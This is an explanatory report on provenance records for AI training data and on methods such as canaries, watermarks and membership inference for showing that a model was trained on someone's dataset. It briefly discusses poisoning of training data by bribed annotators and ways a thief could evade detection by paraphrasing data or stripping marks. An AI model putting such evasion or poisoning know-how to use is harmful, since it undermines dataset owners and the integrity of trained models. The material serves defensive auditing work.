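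MLCommons counts 700,000 datasets with Croissant metadata, and the ODI, a British data institute, reports more than 800,000 on Hugging Face alone. These figures are a poor guide to how many datasets have a usable history. Software can read a file's structure automatically, but somebody has to know where the data came from and enter it. The tool described in *Croissant Baker* includes "responsible AI" information only if the user supplies it. Hashes can also be entered incorrectly. An illustrative example in MLCommons' documentation for Croissant 1.0 has a 32-character code in the field for a SHA-256 hash, which should have 64 characters. A program that checked this hash would reject the file.

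Content credentials, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), attach signed information about a picture, video or recording to the file itself, including who made it and how it was edited. Camera makers, publishers and AI companies use them. The NSA guide recommends them for tracking media but warns that they do not establish whether the content is true. In a labelled dataset, they suit the photographs better than the labels, which are usually in a separate file. Many websites also remove the credentials when someone uploads a picture.

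| Scheme | What it records | Main users | Protection against tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data & Trust Alliance standards | Source, history, legal rights, privacy, age, type, intended use and restrictions | Large companies that exchange business data | No hash or signature among the eight categories |
| Croissant | Licence, creators, files, fields and labels; processing history and terms of use in version 1.1 | Public repositories and researchers | Hashes of files |
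| C2PA content credentials | Maker, edits and tools for one media file | Camera makers, publishers and AI companies | Signature attached to the file |
| NSA and CISA advice | Origin and every later change | Organisations that run AI systems, especially in government and defence | Hashes, signatures and an append-only log |

The list of eight categories comes from the Open Source Initiative's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*. Only the government advice covers the full sequence that the tenant's pair went through, but it offers recommendations rather than a ready-made format for vendors and buyers. No large vendor of expert labels seems to have announced that it delivers signed records of this kind. However, MLCommons reports interest in applying provenance standards to data from companies such as HumanSignal, which makes Label Studio.

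### Licences and origins lost in repackaging

Suppose the housing charity from the earlier example publishes its 20,000 labelled messages for non-commercial research. A volunteer merges them with 30 other datasets, converts everything to one format and uploads the collection under a licence that allows any use. A developer who downloads the collection cannot see the charity's non-commercial condition. If a chatbot trained on it later misbehaves, the developer also cannot tell which of the 31 sources supplied the bad examples.

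In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and lawyers, audited more than 1,800 text datasets used for fine-tuning. Popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of them, and the licence information on those sites had error rates above 50%.

Hashes alone would not have preserved the connection, since converting a file to another format changes its hash even if every word stays the same. The volunteer would have had to record the old and new hashes and the program that converted the file. Croissant 1.1 can record this information. It can also express terms of use in a form that software can check, but people can bypass the check by using software that doesn't read the terms.

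### What the EU will require

The European Union's AI Act sets data rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education, law enforcement and medical devices. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires developers to have suitable practices for managing training data, covering its origin and how they collected, annotated, labelled and cleaned it. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors". It is unclear how the last requirement applies to preference pairs on which honest lawyers disagree a tenth of the time. An annex published by the European Commission also requires the technical documentation to describe the data's provenance and the labelling procedures where relevant.

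The European Commission's *Article 15*, on accuracy and cybersecurity, requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, meaning attempts to manipulate the training data. The same paragraph refers to attacks by "unauthorised third parties". A developer's lawyer might argue that the duty does not cover a bribed annotator, who has permission to enter labels, but this would be a strained reading because the rule explicitly mentions data poisoning.

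Neither article mentions hashes or signatures, and a developer could probably satisfy the provenance rules with careful written records. Technical standards should provide more detail, but most are unfinished. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) lists one published standard, on quality management. The standard that covers poisoning, described in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, is a draft.

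The missing standards are one reason the EU postponed the rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. A chatbot that gives tenants general advice would probably not count as high-risk, but a version that helped a judge decide deposit disputes would.

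### Dishonest labels and undisclosed use of AI

A valid signature shows which account supplied a label, but not whether the labeller believed it. If a developer later suspects that a lawyer who labelled its data took a bribe, it can use the record of who supplied each label to find and remove all the pairs she labelled and identify the models trained on them.

The record can also be wrong even when nobody means to harm the buyer. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid crowd workers to summarise medical abstracts. Using the workers' keystrokes and a classifier trained to recognise machine-written text, they estimated that 33 to 46% had used a language model. The study was small and covered low-paid work, so the rate among lawyers earning $90 an hour may be quite different. But experts also do it when deadlines are short, as did the Mercor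 specialist who pasted her prompts into chatbots.

A buyer who pays $30 for a lawyer's judgement may get one that a chatbot could have produced for a cent or two. Asking several lawyers for the same label may not catch this. If three of them consult the same chatbot, they will tend to agree, and a method that treats agreement as a sign of reliability will give their labels extra weight.

The Data & Trust Alliance's standards have a place to record how data was generated, but a vendor will enter "human" in good faith if it doesn't know that its annotators used AI. Annotators are unlikely to admit using AI if the vendor dismisses those who do. The vendor would probably get better records by allowing some uses, such as checking spelling, and asking annotators to declare them for each task.

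### Annotators' anonymity

A log that names the annotator behind every label is also a permanent record of what thousands of people thought about sensitive questions. Annotators have good reason to object to such a log after the theft of personal data from Mercor.

The vendor can give each annotator a random number, sign labels under that number and store the table of names separately. The buyer can then group the labels by annotator and discard, for example, every label from number 4417. If the vendor uses the same number for every client, two clients who compare files can reconstruct much of an annotator's work history. If it uses a new number for each project, a saboteur rejected by one buyer will look like a new annotator to the next, unless the vendor links the two numbers.

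Group signatures, invented in 1991, go further by hiding the annotators from the buyer completely. Any approved annotator can sign as a member of the group, and only a designated manager can find out who signed. However, the buyer can no longer see that the same person labelled all 150 suspicious pairs.

An append-only log conflicts with the right under European law to have personal data deleted in some circumstances. The vendor can store only hashes in the log and keep names and text in separate records. It can then delete those records when required, and the log will still pass its checks. But once the vendor deletes the record linking an annotator's number to a name, nobody can ask that person why they chose a particular label.

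## How an owner can show that a model was trained on its data

If the owner of a labelled dataset suspects that a rival trained a model on it, the owner can usually only query the model, because the rival keeps its training data secret. An owner who took no precautions can test whether the model responds to the data as if it had been trained on it, but the results are weak evidence. An owner who hid randomly chosen marks in the data beforehand can get much stronger evidence, because it can calculate the chance of a false accusation. In experiments, marks have worked well on small models fine-tuned on documents or on questions with answers, but much less well on preference data. A thief can remove many of the marks by rewriting the text.

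### Comparing familiar and unfamiliar examples

A membership inference test checks whether a model was trained on a particular example. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) presented an early version for models that sort records into categories. With a language model, the tester usually measures the probability the model assigns to each word of the example, since training on an example raises those probabilities. The tester then compares the results with those for similar examples that the model cannot have seen. If a rival's model assigns much higher probabilities to the words of the lawyer's answer about the worn carpet than to those of comparable unseen answers, it may have been trained on that answer.

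A membership inference test, which estimates whether a model was trained on a given example, is rarely conclusive when run on only one example. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) reports that these tests often flag examples that closely resemble the real training data. If a model had learned from someone else's question about a worn carpet, a test could therefore wrongly indicate that it was trained on the owner's similar question.

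Dataset inference pools the results for many examples, so that small differences add up. *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (2026) applied this to distillation, using a small Llama model as the suspect and a Qwen model as the teacher. Tests on single examples barely separated distilled models from independent ones, but pooling 500 examples separated them perfectly. The test relied on 50 distilled and 50 independent comparison models, all trained from the same base model as the suspect. An owner could repeat this only by correctly guessing which base model the rival had used.

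Many of these tests also need the probabilities that the model assigns to words, which many chatbots do not reveal. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) proposes that a trusted arbiter who can obtain them, such as a law enforcement agency, run the test. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) describes a method that needs only the model's answers, but it can fail if the rival trained on fewer than half of the samples. It would probably not detect a thief who used only the 10,000 hardest pairs in the legal dataset.

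### Why the comparison set is the weak point

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that ordinary membership inference can never give sound proof. To accuse a developer fairly, the owner has to show that the test would rarely flag a model that wasn't trained on the data. Nobody outside the company can retrain its model without the data to measure this false-positive rate, so testers estimate it from comparison examples, and the usual ways of choosing those examples are flawed.

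Examples written after the model's training ended cannot have been in its training data, but they also differ from the owner's older examples in other ways. Questions about a 2026 tenancy law may be unfamiliar to a model trained in 2025, whether or not its training data included the owner's older questions. Unpublished drafts are closer in subject to the published examples, but they are usually less polished.

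Publication causes a further problem, because a model can learn about a text from what other people write about it. Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked Harry Potter's name at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still assign a higher probability to the published text than to a version about Leo Osborne.

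A private dataset largely avoids this last problem. Its owner could also withhold 1,000 randomly chosen pairs as a fair comparison set. But the vendor and its annotators have handled those pairs too, so a thief may have them.

### A canary test with 20 entries

Canaries replace the doubtful comparison set with a random draw by the owner. Suppose the owner of a set of legal demonstrations adds 20 questions about invented forms, such as where a tenant should send form T-417. For each answer, the owner rolls a ten-sided die to pick one of ten invented offices. No website or law book contains the answers. The owner later asks the suspect model the 20 questions, with the ten offices as options, and counts how many answers match.

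A model that never saw the entries has a one in ten chance of matching each answer, so it should match about two. This holds even if it always picks the first office on the list, because the die took no account of its habits. The chance of eight or more matches is

P(8 or more) = Σ C(20, i) × 0.1^i × 0.9^(20−i), for i from 8 to 20 ≈ 0.0004

C(20, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 20 answers match. About one in 2,400 models not trained on the data would have eight or more matches. Five matches would be much weaker evidence, since about 4% of such models would have at least that many.

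This answers the objection because the calculation requires no knowledge of how the rival trained its model. Zhang, Das and colleagues give a general version. The owner picks one canary at random from N candidates, publishes it, and later ranks all N by how strongly the model appears to have memorised each. If the model was not trained on the owner's data, the probability that the published canary ranks in the top k is at most k/N.

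The owner also has to show that it did not choose the labels after seeing the model's answers. It can do this by giving a third party a hash of the canary list plus some random characters before it shares the data. It should set the pass mark at the same time.

The test will miss a model that was trained on the data but did not learn the canaries. If a model recalled canaries as often as the small Llama model in Noor and colleagues' experiment recalled repeated items, and guessed the rest, it would match about five of the 20 after each had appeared five times, and 13 or 14 after ten. The owner should therefore repeat each canary in varied wording.

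Preference pairs have only two possible labels, so a model that was not trained on the data would match about 10 of 20 by chance. For evidence of similar strength, the owner would need at least 18 matches, which such a model would have a probability of about 0.0002 of reaching.

*DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used random labels to detect models that had trained on published test questions. It added one of several stock phrases to a tenth of the questions and assigned each phrase a random target answer, which became the label for the questions containing it. With one phrase and ten possible answers, two of five models that had not trained on the questions matched the target by chance. With eight phrases, every model that had trained on the questions matched at least seven targets, and a model that had not would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of doing so.

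### Traces of watermarked text

A watermark is a hidden pattern spread across ordinary text. In one common scheme, a secret key and the preceding two tokens determine which quarter of the vocabulary forms a "green list" for the next token, and the model writing the text slightly favours green tokens. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can count the green tokens and find that they exceed the expected 25%. A second model trained on this text learns some of its word sequences, so it also chooses green tokens slightly more often than expected.

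Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, tested whether they could detect that a model had been trained on watermarked text. They fine-tuned an older Llama model on 100,000 instructions and answers written by a Llama 2 model. When they knew the watermarked texts and could see only the suspect model's answers, they detected the training with just 1% of the data watermarked. A model that had not been trained on watermarked text would produce a result that strong less than once in ten billion tests. When they did not know which texts the suspect model had been trained on, they needed about 10% of the data to be watermarked, and the chance of a false alarm was one in 100,000. The second case would apply to a developer whose rival distils its chatbot through fake accounts, because the developer would not know which texts the rival had used.

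Such tiny probabilities are reliable only if they are calculated correctly. A model often copies phrases from its prompt, so if the prompt contains watermarked text, the answer will contain green tokens regardless of what the model was trained on. Before Sander and colleagues excluded these repetitions, their test gave models that had not been trained on watermarked text a result that should have occurred by chance less than once in 10^30 tries.

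Lawyers' own writing has no watermark, so the owner would have to get a model to rewrite it to add one. In *Leave No TRACE*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewrote whole datasets this way, then scored the suspect model's output where the next word was hardest to predict. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) made smaller edits in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*. They drew 250 pairs of common words at random and had GPT-5 adjust 1,000 test questions so that the paired words appeared together more often. They then had each suspect model write 20,000 questions and checked whether the chosen pairs stood out from other pairs. This method detected training in 58 of 60 runs, compared with 36 for TRACE. TRACE had done better in its own paper, mostly on datasets with longer answers.

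### The strongest results

*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses sequences of invisible characters hidden in documents. Each sequence has two halves, placed in different parts of the text. The tester gives the model the first half and checks whether it produces the second, then repeats the test with 99 sequences that were never hidden in any document. In more than 100,000 attempts, none of these unused sequences appeared. Adding unmarked documents did not consistently weaken the effect, even when the marked ones made up only 0.25% of the total. This fits the results of the poisoning experiments.

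The best evidence for preference data comes from *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026), which considers a customer who wants to know whether an AI service is secretly training on its documents. The customer adds a rare marker to some of the documents and gives better ratings to replies that contain a distinctive sign, such as a string of emoji. If the service trains on the ratings and documents together, the model should become slightly more likely to use the sign when it sees the marker. To test this, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz trained 100 models, half of them on the forbidden documents.

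| Mark | Amount marked | What the tester needs | Detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters (Li and colleagues) | 40 to 60 of 1,000 documents | The model's answers | 96.7% of marks | None seen; guaranteed limit of 1% |
| Phrases with random answers (Cheng and colleagues) | One question in ten | The model's answers | All five models | 0.000073% on the harder benchmark |
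| Word pairs (Huang and colleagues) | All 1,000 questions | 20,000 answers | 58 of 60 runs | Guaranteed limit of 5% |
| Ratings that favour a style (Chen and colleagues) | 1% of the training records | Word probabilities | 67% of models | 10% |

The test in the last row is much weaker than the others. If one service in ten were breaking its promise, more than half of the test's accusations would be wrong. It could help a customer decide whom to investigate but could not support an accusation by itself. An owner of preference pairs may do better to mark the text of the responses too, although models memorise less of that text when it reaches them only through a reward model.

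The other results come from models far smaller than today's leading ones, and several of the experiments trained only a small set of added weights. Li and colleagues do not claim that their method works after reinforcement learning.

### Paraphrasing, filtering and distillation

A thief could have a model reword all 100,000 legal pairs for about $2,700, at $20 per million tokens. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (2026) simulates this by having a DeepSeek model change the wording but keep the names and level of vocabulary, so the copy remains useful for training. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) tried nine membership tests on models fine-tuned on paraphrases, and the tests became much less accurate.

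Some marks are also easy to remove. The invisible characters survived six standard data-cleaning pipelines, but anyone who suspects they are there can delete them with a simple filter. The word-pair mark mostly survived random deletions and synonym swaps, but Huang and colleagues do not claim that it would survive a complete rewrite.

Marks that depend on meaning last longer. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) describes canaries that link an invented term to a real subject. Its test had a 90% chance of ranking a model trained on the canaries above one that was not, and this fell only to 86% when the whole dataset was paraphrased. However, the test flagged just 56% of cases even without paraphrasing. The invented offices should also survive rewording, because a paraphrase has to keep the name of the office. A thief could still find them by checking whether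 each form exists.

Further training weakens a mark but does not necessarily remove it. TRACE still gave a highly significant result after a model had trained on 2.9 million unmarked examples. Distillation probably removes canaries more effectively. If a rival distils a chatbot that learned about form T-417, the rival's model will learn the answer only if the rival happens to ask the chatbot about that form.

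### What a positive result proves

Fifteen matches out of 20 would be very strong evidence that the canaries influenced the model. The matches would not show who took the data or whether the rival knew it was stolen, since the rival might have bought it from a dealer who lied about its origin.

The owner can also find out whose copy was used by giving each recipient a copy with different random answers. A model trained on the vendor's copy should match many of the answers in that copy and about two in any other. With 50 copies, there is about a 2% chance that at least one copy not used in training reaches the pass mark of eight matches. Raising the pass mark to ten reduces this to about 0.04%. Li and colleagues tested up to 50 distinct marks in one training set and could still detect them, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues correctly told two datasets apart by their keys.

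Giving each recipient a different copy lets the owner identify whose copy leaked, but not how it leaked. If intruders steal the vendor's copy, the evidence looks the same as if the vendor had secretly sold it. A thief who obtains two copies can also compare them, and would find different answers for about 18 of the 20 canaries.

An owner could also frame a rival by putting its canaries on a public web page for the rival's crawler to collect. The hash lodged in advance proves when the owner chose the answers, but not that the owner kept them secret afterwards. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not protect against someone who deliberately reuses a known mark.

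A negative result proves little, since the thief may have removed the marks or used only part of the data.

### What marks do to the dataset

Twenty canaries repeated ten times make up only 0.2% of the legal dataset, but training on them teaches the owner's chatbot falsehoods. It might tell a real tenant to file form T-417. The owner can limit this risk by writing canaries about subjects that no customer will ask about. Cheng and colleagues replaced a tenth of the entries in their experiments. Doing the same here would waste a tenth of the lawyers' work, but an owner could add marked entries instead.

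Rewriting also risks changing the meaning of the data. In an evaluation by a judge model, Huang and colleagues' edits preserved the answers to 96% of general-knowledge questions, compared with 84% for a full rewrite with the watermark that TRACE uses. Even a 4% error rate would affect 4,000 of the legal pairs, and an error might reverse which response is better. Invisible characters leave the wording unchanged but alter the file's hash, so the owner has to sign the marked version.

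A vendor that marks data also needs to tell its buyers, because their models will test positive too and their filters may mistake the canaries for poisoning.

### Whether courts accept this evidence

No court seems to have ruled on whether a canary or watermark test can prove that a developer trained on someone's data. Ertan and colleagues point out that the court in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 case about books, relied on documents and the company's admissions, without any technical analysis of the model.

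They also argue that a test cannot be reliable evidence if the accused developer can defeat it by paraphrasing the data. This is a good reason not to clear a developer whose model passes the test. It is a weaker objection to a positive canary result, because paraphrasing hides real use of the data but does not make a model that was never trained on the data match the canary's random answers.

Li and colleagues expect the value of such tests to depend on how legal standards develop, and suggest that a positive result might encourage judges to presume that a developer used the data. It might also persuade a judge to order the developer to disclose its training records, which could show where the files came from.
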